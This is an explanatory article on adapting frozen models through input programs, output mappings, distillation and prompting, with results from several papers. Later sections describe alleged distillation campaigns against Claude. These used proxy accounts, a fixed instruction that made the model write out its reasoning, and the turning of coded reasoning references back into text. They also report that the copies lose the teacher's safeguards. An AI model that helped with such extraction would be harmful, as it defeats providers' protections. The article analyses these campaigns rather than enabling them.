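BAR averages the scores of the several labels that stand for each class, weighting them equally however closely each one tracks the class. For example, if "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" stand for autism and score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the score for autism is 0.2. Tsai and colleagues used five labels per diagnosis for the brain scans and ten per class for the other medical tasks, and found that accuracy rose with the number of labels.

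### Bayesian mappings

Cai and colleagues give each pair of source label and target class its own weight. Let N(s, t) be the number of training images of class t whose top label is s, and N(s) the number of all training images whose top label is s. The weight starts as

w(s, t) = N(s, t) / (N(s) + λ)

which estimates how likely class t is when the model returns label s. The constant λ, which they set to 1, reduces the weight of labels that seldom appear. They then divide the weights for each class by their total, so that they sum to one. The score for class t is the sum of w(s, t) times the model's score for s, over all source labels.

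The paper's example has three photographs of dogs and one of a cat. The model labels two of the dogs "cocker spaniel", the third "English springer" and the cat "Egyptian cat". With λ = 1, "cocker spaniel" starts with a weight of 2/3 and "English springer" with 1/2. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.43. "Egyptian cat" gets the whole weight for cats because it is the only cat label.

Suppose a new photograph scores 2 for "cocker spaniel", 5 for "English springer" and 3 for "Egyptian cat". The Bayesian mapping gives dogs 0.57 × 2 + 0.43 × 5 = 3.3 and cats 3, so the answer is "dog". A frequency-based one-to-one mapping would pair dogs with "cocker spaniel" alone, giving dogs 2 and cats 3, so the answer would be "cat".

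A second version adds up the probabilities of the top K labels for each image, rather than counting only the top one. K is 15% of the number of target classes, rounded down, so it is 15 for 102 kinds of flower but only 1 for a task with ten classes.

Cai and colleagues also give a proof that weighted mappings do at least as well as one-to-one mappings when there are two source labels and two target classes. One of its two cases assumes a one-to-one mapping with the labels reversed, which counting would have avoided. The other confuses two probabilities. Their experiments are better evidence. On a ResNet-18, the two weighted mappings averaged 45.3% and 46.7% accuracy over twelve datasets, compared with 40.6% for the best one-to-one mapping. All three results used an input program trained for 200 epochs.

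### The one-pass method

*You Only Reprogram Once*, the method of Li and colleagues, fits weights to the whole score vector and trains no input program. Suppose the model has m source labels and the new task has k classes. The method has six steps:

1. Send each of the n training images once and record its scores as a list z of m numbers.
2. Keep three running totals: the number of images in each class, n_c; the sum of their score lists, s_c; and Q, the sum of zzᵀ over all images.
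3. Compute the mean score list of each class, μ_c = s_c/n_c.
4. Compute one covariance matrix for all the classes, C = (Q − Σ s_c s_cᵀ/n_c)/(n − k), where the sum runs over the classes. Its entries measure how the scores of two labels rise and fall together among images of the same class.
5. Shrink this matrix towards a simpler one: C_ρ = (1 − ρ)C + ρ·(tr C/m)·I. Here tr C is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and ρ is between 0 and 1.
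6. For a new image, compute g_c(z) = μ_cᵀC_ρ⁻¹z − ½μ_cᵀC_ρ⁻¹μ_c + ln(n_c/n) for each class, and answer with the class that has the highest value.

The formula in step 6 follows from assuming that the score lists of each class have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around their mean, with the same spread in every class. The logarithm of that distribution contains the term −½(z − μ_c)ᵀC⁻¹(z − μ_c). When this term is multiplied out, the quadratic part, −½zᵀC⁻¹z, is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is chosen. The remaining terms form an affine rule, a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. Statisticians call this technique linear discriminant analysis, and it goes back to a 1936 paper by Ronald Fisher.

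Shrinkage matters because step 6 uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has about 500,000 distinct entries for 1,000 labels. Without shrinkage, the 930 training scans in the autism task would be too few for an inverse to exist. Li and colleagues try six values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.8 and keep the one with the best accuracy on separate validation images. This takes one query per validation image because all six values can use the same totals. In their tests on CLIP with 16 images per class, shrinkage raised average accuracy from 72.7% to 77.2%.

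### A worked example

Take two classes, A and B, and a model with three labels. The raw scores for four training images, invented for illustration, are:

| Image | Class | Goldfish | Tench | Hammerhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 7 | 3 | 4 |

"Goldfish" is the top label for every image, so no mapping based on the top label can tell A from B. The full ranking can't either, since the labels fall in the same order for images 1 and 3, and for images 2 and 4. No single score separates the classes, because the tench score is 3 for both image 1 and image 4.

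The class means are (8, 2, 3) for A and (8, 4, 3) for B. Every image differs from its class mean by (1, 1, −1) or by (−1, −1, 1), so "goldfish" and "tench" rise together while "hammerhead" falls. The covariance matrix and its shrunken version with ρ = 0.5 are:

C = [2, 2, −2; 2, 2, −2; −2, −2, 2]

C_ρ = [2, 1, −1; 1, 2, −1; −1, −1, 2]

C has no inverse, but C_ρ does. Step 6 gives class A the weights (6.25, 0.25, 4.75) and the constant −32.375, and class B the weights (5.75, 1.75, 5.25) and the constant −34.375. The ln(n_c/n) terms are equal and cancel. Subtracting one rule from the other leaves

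g_A − g_B = 0.5 × goldfish − 1.5 × tench − 0.5 × hammerhead + 2

This is 1 and 2 for the two class A images and −2 and −1 for the two class B images, so the rule classifies all four correctly.

A new image with scores of (10, 4, 1) gets 0.5 and goes to class A. Its tench score equals the average for class B, but its high goldfish score and low hammerhead score explain this. In both classes, the tench score rises as the goldfish score rises and the hammerhead score falls.

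### Results on twelve datasets

The table gives average accuracy over the same twelve image datasets. All the mappings above the one-pass rows used an input program trained with gradients for 200 epochs. The last two rows are averages of the results that Chen and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-101 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random one-to-one | 27.2% | n/a | Cai and colleagues |
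| Frequency-based one-to-one | 37.2% | 47.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| One-to-one, recounted each epoch | 40.6% | 50.0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Bayesian, top label | 45.3% | 53.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| Bayesian, top few labels | 46.7% | 53.8% | Cai and colleagues |
| Trained linear output layer | 56.3% | 71.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| One-pass, images placed as above | 54.7% | 67.4% | Li and colleagues |
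| One-pass, images resized to 192 × 192 | 68.6% | 78.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear probing | 67.9% | 76.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.8% | 87.4% | Chen and colleagues |

Part of the gap between 68.6% and 46.7%, the comparison Li and colleagues emphasise, comes from the size of the images. The older experiments put each picture in the middle of a 224 × 224 canvas without enlarging it, so a CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 pixels on a side, filled only 2% of the canvas. Enlarging the photographs raised the one-pass method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.7% to 86.2% with ResNet-18.

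With the old placement, the one-pass method still beat the Bayesian mappings by 8 points on ResNet-18 and by almost 14 on ResNeXt-101, but it scored lower than the trained output layer on both. In a third set of experiments, on ResNet-18, every method enlarged the pictures to fill the canvas and placed the program on top of them. With this placement, the one-pass method averaged 69.1%, the trained layer 60.8% and the better Bayesian mapping 50.7%.

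A trained linear layer can represent nearly any rule that the one-pass method finds, so the layer's lower score in that comparison probably comes from how it was trained or from the program trained alongside it. The one-pass method beats the earlier formula-based mappings on average in every setting, but its lead over a trained layer depends on the set-up.

The one-pass method has its largest advantage on tasks where the classes differ in small details. On photographs of 196 car models, ResNet-18 scored 7.7% with the better Bayesian mapping and 34.9% with the one-pass method (22.5% with the old placement). The model's output scores evidently contained information about the cars that the earlier mappings had discarded.

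### House numbers

SVHN, a dataset of digits from house numbers, is the main exception. There, the recounted one-to-one mapping, which uses a trained program, scored higher than the one-pass method in all three settings. The scores were 75.2% against 72.3% for ResNet-18 with a border around the picture, 81.4% against 56.5% for ResNeXt-101 with a border, and 78.3% against 60.6% for ResNet-18 with full-size pictures.

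The weakness seems to lie in the features the models extract from the pictures. Linear probing, which reads these internal features directly, scored only 65.0% and 51.0% on the two models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Training a model to name objects does little to make its features distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Li and colleagues tested this by holding the output rule fixed and training an input program for 20 epochs. Accuracy rose to 76.0%, 63.3% and 83.4%, a gain that must have come from the changed input. The pattern was similar but weaker for traffic signs. With full-size pictures, the one-pass method scored 75.9%, and a Bayesian mapping with a trained program scored 82.1%.

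That extra training needs gradients, which an API customer would again have to estimate from queries. But the training is often unnecessary. In 55% of the runs on ResNet-18 with a border, the version without a trained program scored better on the validation images.

### Results on CLIP

For CLIP, Li and colleagues took 20 written descriptions of each target class from an earlier method, DVP, and used the similarity between an image and each description as a score. For 102 kinds of flower, this gives 2,040 scores per image. With 16 training images per class, the one-pass method averaged 77.2% over eleven datasets and four versions of CLIP. DVP, which trains several input programs, averaged 71.4%, the best result among the earlier methods in their main comparison.

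The gain was 8.4 points on the version with the lowest accuracy and 1.5 points on the version with the highest. Results also varied by task. On one version, the one-pass method raised accuracy on car models from 56.5% to 71.8% but lowered it on satellite photographs from 88.5% to 82.3%.

The method is also fast, taking 17 seconds to fit to the flower dataset, while the competing methods took between 45 minutes and almost two hours. A service that charged per image would bill for at most 2,040 images before testing, with 1,632 for training and up to 408 for validation.

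### What a service has to return

Li and colleagues say their method suits black-box models that return full score vectors, but they ran every experiment on models with public weights and report no test on a real API.

The public models also return raw scores, whereas many services return probabilities. Taking the logarithms of a full set of probabilities recovers an image's raw scores, apart from a constant added to all of them. But the useful differences can be among very small probabilities. In the worked example, "goldfish" has a probability between 94% and 99.7% in every image, while "tench" has about 0.2% in class A and 1.7% to 1.8% in class B. A service that hides labels below 55%, as Amazon's does by default, would return only "goldfish" for all four images.

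If a service shows only the top ten labels, the missing scores differ from image to image, and the customer has to fill the gaps before computing a covariance. Li and colleagues discarded 5% of the scores in their CLIP tests and lost only 0.2 points, but they always dropped the same ones for a given task. It isn't known how accurate the method would be with only ten scores per image.

Using more scores can lower accuracy with some methods. When Cai and colleagues built their mapping from all 1,000 probabilities instead of the top few, average accuracy with ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% to 44.2%. On pet breeds it fell from 70.6% to 59.9%, apparently because many irrelevant labels each added a little noise. The one-pass method can use the covariance matrix to reduce the influence of such labels.

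With a single label per image, the best possible mapping is a lookup table that gives each source label the target class it most often accompanies. Its accuracy is the share of images that belong to the most common class for their label. That is 100% for the four photographs of dogs and a cat, and 50% for the four goldfish. The first Bayesian mapping counts only top labels, but it uses all the scores to classify a new image, so its published accuracy doesn't apply to a service that returns only one label.

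The number of labels also limits what an output mapping can do. With Clarifai's two-label service, the one-pass method could only choose a cut-off for one number. A trained input program can work with few labels, as Tsai and colleagues found with this service, because it changes what the model computes, whereas an output mapping can use only the returned scores.

### Repurposing or feature extraction?

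A customer who fits a classifier to the returned scores does not change the model, and changes the images only by resizing them. For the 102 kinds of flower, the one-pass classifier has 102,102 parameters, with 1,000 weights and a constant for each class. One could object that the customer has built a new classifier and is only using the service to extract features for it.

The mathematics supports this objection. ResNet-18 turns 512 internal features h into 1,000 raw scores, z = Wh + b. If the 512 columns of W are linearly independent, the scores determine the features, and any linear classifier on h has an equivalent on z. The customer doesn't need to know W, because fitting a classifier to the scores finds suitable weights directly. With ResNet-50, some information may be lost because it has 2,048 features and only 1,000 scores.

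The same holds for CLIP when there are more descriptions than features. As a shortcut, Li and colleagues computed their CLIP results from the model's internal image features, and they prove that this gives the same classifier as using the scores. They also note that Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of discriminant analysis to CLIP's features in 2024.

The measured accuracies fit this explanation. On ResNet-18, the one-pass method and linear probing differ by less than two points on eleven of the twelve datasets, although the experiments come from different groups that prepared the images differently. On the twelfth, SVHN, they differ by seven points.

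This is arguably still repurposing, because the hosted model does nearly all of the computation for a task its provider never intended. The two uses also look alike to the provider, which in both cases receives brain scans and returns scores for classes such as goldfish and hammerhead.

Reprogramming, as defined here, transforms the inputs and reinterprets the outputs, and the one-pass method does only the second. With a one-to-one mapping, the answer is one of the model's own labels, renamed. When the customer instead fits a thousand weights per class, the customer's classifier separates the classes, and the model is more accurately called a feature extractor. The difference between internal features and ordinary outputs is therefore small. Someone who receives every raw score from a ResNet-18 can get the same result as linear probing without access to the layer that linear probing reads.

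Every model in these experiments is public, so anyone can download it, read its features without paying for queries, and fine-tune it if the features fall short. On ResNet-18, full fine-tuning scored 15 points higher on average than the one-pass method, and it reached 96.5% on SVHN. A hosted service is worth paying for only if its scores are more useful than the features of the best model the customer can download. None of the experiments compares a commercial service's scores with a public model's features.

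For the brain scans, neither option looks strong. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same kind of autism data, linear probing scored 65.4% on ResNet-18, 55.8% on ResNet-50 and 54.8% on ResNeXt-101. A one-pass classifier on the scores would probably do about as well as linear probing. Input programs trained with gradients and a recounted mapping reached 76.9%, 63.5% and 67.3%, so changing the input helped on all three models.

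Full fine-tuning scored 60.6%, 70.2% and 73.1%. The ResNet-50 result is far higher than Tsai and colleagues reported for the same design, which is further evidence that their fine-tuning baseline was weak. The one-pass method would still be cheap to try on a hosted classifier. At the price they paid Microsoft, one query for each of the 930 training scans would cost $1.86, about a tenth of the cost of their best run there.

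## Copying a model through its outputs

A customer who can't change a hosted model can still use its answers to train a model of their own, which they can then adapt with any kind of transfer learning. With image classifiers, training on the hosted model's answers takes few queries and usually works better than searching for an input program through an API. Most of the accuracy, however, seems to come from the customer's own model and labelled examples. With language models, American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying on a very large scale, but outsiders can check little of the evidence.

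### Training on another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The customer sends inputs to the teacher, records the score vector p_S that comes back for each, and adjusts the student until its own scores, p_L, are close to the teacher's. The usual loss for one input is

L = −Σⱼ p_S,j ln p_L,j

where the sum runs over the labels j. If the teacher gave 1 to the correct label and 0 to every other, this would be the ordinary loss, −ln p.

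Suppose the teacher scores an image 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three labels, and the student scores it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.887, and its minimum, reached when the student's scores match the teacher's, is 0.802. The difference of 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The slopes of the loss with respect to the student's raw scores are the student's scores minus the teacher's, p_L − p_S, or (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so a training step raises the first raw score and lowers the other two.

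The customer has every number needed to train the student, because the API returns the teacher's scores and the student runs on the customer's own computer. Backpropagation passes only through the student, so the customer doesn't need the teacher's gradients, which the API hides.

If a service returns only text, the customer can train the student to predict the teacher's tokens, with a loss of −ln p_L for each token. When the teacher samples its tokens from p_S, token j appears a fraction p_S,j of the time, so on average this loss equals the formula above. But one sampled token carries much less information than a full list of probabilities, so the customer needs more responses.

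### Copying behaviour without recovering parameters

Model extraction means reconstructing a hosted model from its outputs. The aim can be to build a model that behaves like the original or to recover the original's parameters, which is much harder.

A copy that matches a model's outputs exactly can still respond differently to fine-tuning. In the two-parameter model used to explain fine-tuning, a copy with both parameters set to 1 gives the same outputs as the original, but the gradient step that raised the original's output from 3 to 3.78 raises the copy's only to 3.37.

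A model's outputs can reveal some of its parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The recovered layers may differ from the originals, but only in ways that don't affect the outputs.

Transfer learning doesn't require the original model's parameters, because it can be done on a copy trained on the model's outputs. The copier can change the copy's weights, compute gradients through it and read its internal features, so full fine-tuning, LoRA and linear probing all work on it. These methods work equally well on any open model, so the advantage of a copy depends on how much it gains from its teacher.

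### One query per training image

Zhang and colleagues designed a small-scale version of this for image services, which they call AReS. It needs a pretrained image encoder that the customer can run locally, as BlackVIP does. The method has four steps:

1. Send each training image to the service once and save the probabilities it returns.
2. Add a new linear layer to the frozen local encoder and train it to reproduce those probabilities, using the distillation loss. Zhang and colleagues call this step priming.
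3. Freeze the result and train an input program for the target task on it, with true gradients. If the service has fixed labels of its own, a Bayesian mapping translates them into the target classes.
4. Classify new images locally, with no further queries.

For features z, the update in step 2 is W ← W − α(p_L − p_S)zᵀ. This is the linear-probing update with the service's probabilities in place of the correct answers. The layer has one output for each of the service's labels, so with 768 features it has 7,690 parameters for ten labels and 769,000 for the 1,000 labels of an ImageNet classifier.

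Priming doesn't use the customer's labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. In tests on the EuroSAT satellite photographs, accuracy rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues added more unlabelled images. BAR and BlackVIP can't use such images because their loss depends on the correct label.

The query savings are very large. On the same EuroSAT task that defeated query-based reprogramming on GPT-4o, the results were:

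| Hosted model | Unmodified | BlackVIP | AReS | Queries or cost, BlackVIP | Queries or cost, AReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 60.1% | 87.2% | $101.00 | $0.30 |
| Clarifai | n/a | 72.1% | 83.2% | $67.30 | $0.20 |
| LLaVA | 40.1% | 39.4% | 73.1% | about 10 million | 160 |

The dollar figures cover only the service's charges, not the customer's local computing costs, which are modest. Training on ten datasets with CLIP as the service took 3.7 hours in total on one graphics card, compared with 197.5 hours for BlackVIP.

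### Most of the accuracy comes from local training

AReS scored 27.8 points higher than GPT-4o on its own, but that comparison credits the service with work done elsewhere. GPT-4o had seen no labelled examples, while AReS had 160 labelled images and a good local encoder to train on them. To separate the contributions, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method, with CLIP as the hosted model:

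| Method on EuroSAT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP with written class names, no training | 47.9% |
| Local encoder, priming only | 45.6% |
| Local encoder, input program only | 70.6% |
| Local encoder, linear probing only | 73.8% |
| Local encoder, input program and linear probing | 80.1% |
| AReS: priming, then an input program | 85.7% |

Local training alone reached 80.1% without a single query. CLIP's answers added 5.6 points, about 15% of the improvement over using CLIP directly.

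Even that may be an overestimate. The 85.7% is for the best of four versions of CLIP. With the other three as the service, AReS scored 81.8%, 81.9% and 82.0%, less than two percentage points above local training. Those three versions scored only 33% to 45% on their own, so the student could hardly have reached 82% by imitation alone.

The teacher matters more when the local encoder is weaker. With a ResNet-50 as the encoder, the average over the four services fell from 82.9% to 68.1%, and results for individual services ranged from 62.2% to 78.6%.

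The ablation used CLIP, so it doesn't directly measure what GPT-4o contributed, but it used the same dataset and number of training images. If it also used the same local encoder, GPT-4o's answers improved the result by about seven points over local training alone and Clarifai's by about three, while LLaVA's made it seven points worse. A customer with 160 labelled satellite photographs should probably train a local model first, then spend 30 cents to see whether GPT-4o improves it.

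EuroSAT is also one of the tasks that suit the method best. Averaged over ten datasets, AReS raised accuracy from CLIP's 57.2% to 65.4%. Accuracy rose by 45.3 points on house numbers and 37.8 on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, which together exceed the net gain summed over all ten datasets. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 68.8% on food photographs and from 65.2% to 43.2% on car models. CLIP already recognised many dishes and cars, and the copy lacked much of that ability.

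Zhang and colleagues deal with this by choosing between the two models for each dataset. If the copy looks much worse than the service after training, the customer keeps using the service. This raised the average to 69.3%, but the customer has to pay for every new photograph of food or cars.

With an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the service, AReS averaged 50.4%, compared with 45.3% for an input program on the local encoder alone. Both methods did poorly on some tasks. AReS identified only 4.7% of car models correctly, while Li and colleagues' one-pass method reached 34.9% with a ResNet-18. With fewer than eight images per class on EuroSAT, AReS did no better than the query-based methods and sometimes did slightly worse.

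### A guarantee with a gap

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let R_S be the loss of the service with its best possible input program, R_L the loss of the primed local model with its own best program, and ε a limit on how much the two models' outputs differ on average. Then

R_L − ε ≤ R_S ≤ R_L

If priming makes ε small, reprogramming the copy is nearly as good as reprogramming the service.

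The right-hand inequality depends on the service being the better model for the task, which isn't always true. On house numbers, the reprogrammed copy was correct 63.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for CLIP itself with a gradient-trained program.

The left-hand inequality requires the two models to agree on images that contain the service's best program. Priming only trains them to agree on unaltered images, and a program can change an image drastically. A good match on unaltered images therefore doesn't ensure that ε is small on images that contain the program.

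### Does this still reuse the cloud model?

Zhang and colleagues present AReS as a way to reprogram hosted models, and they distinguish priming from distillation by purpose. Distillation normally produces a finished student that shares the teacher's labels, whereas priming only prepares a local model for the next step. Priming works even if the service's labels are unrelated to the target task. For example, the local model can learn from photographs of flowers how an ImageNet classifier distributes its scores across classes.

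Although its purpose is different, AReS trains a student model on the hosted model's output probabilities with the usual distillation loss, updating only the student's last layer. The customer then reprograms the student locally, and the hosted model has no part in the target task. AReS is therefore better described as distillation followed by local reprogramming.

Someone using AReS can work offline after the training queries, which BAR doesn't allow. But they get only as much of the hosted model's ability as a local encoder can learn from a few answers. The results on food and cars suggest that this is a small part on tasks that the hosted model does well and the local one does badly, which is where it would be most valuable.

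For the brain scans, copying an object-recognition service has little appeal, since open models trained on the same kinds of photographs already exist.

### Alleged campaigns against language models

Developers of language models distil on a far larger scale, training all or much of the student, often on millions of the teacher's responses. This is common when the developer owns the teacher or has permission to distil it. AI companies, for example, make small, cheap models from their large ones.

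Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies in February 2026 of harvesting their models' outputs without permission. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories.

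Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most detailed figures. The first three rows below come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and the others from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is a request and Claude's response.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported in February | n/a |
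| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reported in February | hundreds |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported in February | n/a |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days, March–April | over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May–July | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July | 273 in one ten-day episode |
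| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | n/a |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three February campaigns. The companies can't be ranked by their total exchanges because the totals cover such different lengths of time. For example, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks came at a faster rate than Moonshot's 23 million in up to three months.

Anthropic gave another figure for Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice.

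### What the accused companies allegedly collected

The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba then allegedly used the transcripts to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models.

A model's reasoning is valuable to someone copying the model because it shows the steps as well as the result. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the reasoning instead of the raw text, and later requests can use that reference. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

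Some of the alleged collection used conversations from the companies' own users. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected customers. Xiaomi allegedly replayed saved user sessions containing names, contact details and company data through Claude.

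Other uses don't fit the definition of distillation as neatly. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which supplies a reward for training by trial and error. Zhipu allegedly had Claude clean up reasoning transcripts it had already collected, and this accounted for most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June. The number of exchanges can therefore differ from the number of training examples.

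A company can also get a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller under a shell company. The queries then come from real users with ordinary requests, so the provider is much less likely to spot a pattern in them.

### How Anthropic says it identified them

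Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. The accused companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment details. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic says it identified the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. A single request, such as one for help with data analysis, looks harmless. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic in synchronised patterns. Anthropic also built classifiers to recognise attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning.

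Anthropic used IP addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity to link the accounts to companies. It says the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

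The evidence for coordinated use of Claude therefore seems fairly strong, if Anthropic describes it accurately. Linking that use to a particular company is harder, because proxies serve many customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba.

### Replies and government action

None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government has denied the wider accusations. Its embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

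The US government adopted the companies' position over the following months:

- On 23 April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered the White House's accusation. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* quotes the memo as blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". The embassy called the claim "pure slander".
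- In a cable to its diplomats, the State Department asked them to raise the matter with other governments, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.
- On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models.

The advisory's claims are broader than Anthropic's figures. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the advisory covers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, alleges distillation involving "billions of tokens" since at least late 2024, and says the Chinese government is "likely" aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*,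 the advisory also lists the models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests.

Kundu reports that two days after the letter about Alibaba, the Commerce Department imposed strict limits on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of concern that China could exploit them, and Anthropic withdrew public access. The timing doesn't show that the letter prompted the limits. By September, Anthropic was again describing Fable as generally accessible.

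### Allegation and independent evidence

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and cited the campaigns in its February statement to argue for them. It argued that if Chinese laboratories owe their progress to copying, that progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. The argument may be correct, but the account records behind it aren't public.

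The three agencies' joint advisory is better evidence than another company's complaint, since the agencies can draw on their own intelligence. But they may also have relied on what the complaining companies told them, in which case the advisory is only partly independent. It also isn't a court ruling, and the accused companies have had no formal opportunity to challenge the evidence.

Showing that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is much harder than showing that it happened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. To measure that role, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

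### How much ability text can transfer

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can produce "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that the gains spread to subjects that hardly appear in the exchanges, including biology and hacking, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. It gives no figures for these claims.

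In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model, R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's text.

That is a large transfer from text alone, without the teacher's probabilities. It also makes Anthropic's claim of significant uplift plausible, since Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Exchanges and examples aren't equivalent, though, because a single coding task can take dozens of exchanges. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning, which a provider can withhold.

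Earlier results were much weaker. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the fine-tuned models' answers, but the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks their training examples didn't cover. The starting models were weaker than the ones DeepSeek used, and most of ChatGPT's answers contained no long reasoning. Either difference could explain the weaker results.

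The 2023 result also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that a model trained on the exchanges improves even in subjects they barely cover. Reasoning transcripts may transfer more general skills than short answers do, but testing that would require measurements on subjects left out of the training data, and Anthropic hasn't published any.

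## Repurposing language models by instruction

A customer can give a language model a new task by describing it in ordinary words, perhaps with a few worked examples. This requires no training or local copy of the model, and it works with a service that returns only text. But it is a problem for businesses that build narrow assistants on general models, because the assistants' users can also give them new tasks. In a 2025 test, the two best models refused at least 95% of off-topic requests and still answered nearly all legitimate questions. Many smaller models failed at one or the other.

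### How worked examples steer a frozen model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens before it. Suppose a shop wants to sort customer messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other". It sends the model a sentence explaining the categories, some old messages, each followed by its correct category, and then the new message with the category left blank. The shop takes the model's most probable continuation as the answer.

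If c is the instruction, (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k) are the worked examples and x is the new message, the model gives category y the probability

p(y | c, x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x; θ)

The parameters θ stay the same whatever the examples are. The examples change only the intermediate values, because the model's attention layers use all the earlier tokens when they process the new message. Researchers call this in-context learning.

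The model does not retain the instruction or examples after a request, so the shop has to send them again with every message. An instruction of 100 tokens and 20 examples of 40 tokens each add 900 tokens to every request, or 9 million tokens over 10,000 messages. Fine-tuning would store the same information in the model's weights, so the shop would not have to resend it.

In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey of ways to adapt frozen models, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) suggest that prompting works because large models learn many partial skills during training and a prompt activates the relevant ones. They add that a complete theory is still missing.

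An instruction alone is of little use to the person with the brain scans. They would have to describe how the scans of people with autism differ, which is what they want the classifier to find out. They would need to give the model the labelled scans as worked examples from which it could infer the pattern.

### One formula for three methods

Ye and colleagues describe reprogramming, prompt tuning and instruction with a single formula:

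f′(x) = O_ω(f(I_{λ,τ,ℓ}(x, c); θ))

f is the frozen model, and f′ is the same model doing the new task. The function I prepares the input x, using any instructions or examples c, and O turns the model's output into an answer. The subscripts stand for the user's choices of what to add (λ), how to combine it with the input (τ), where in the model to add it (ℓ), and which rule to use for reading the output (ω).

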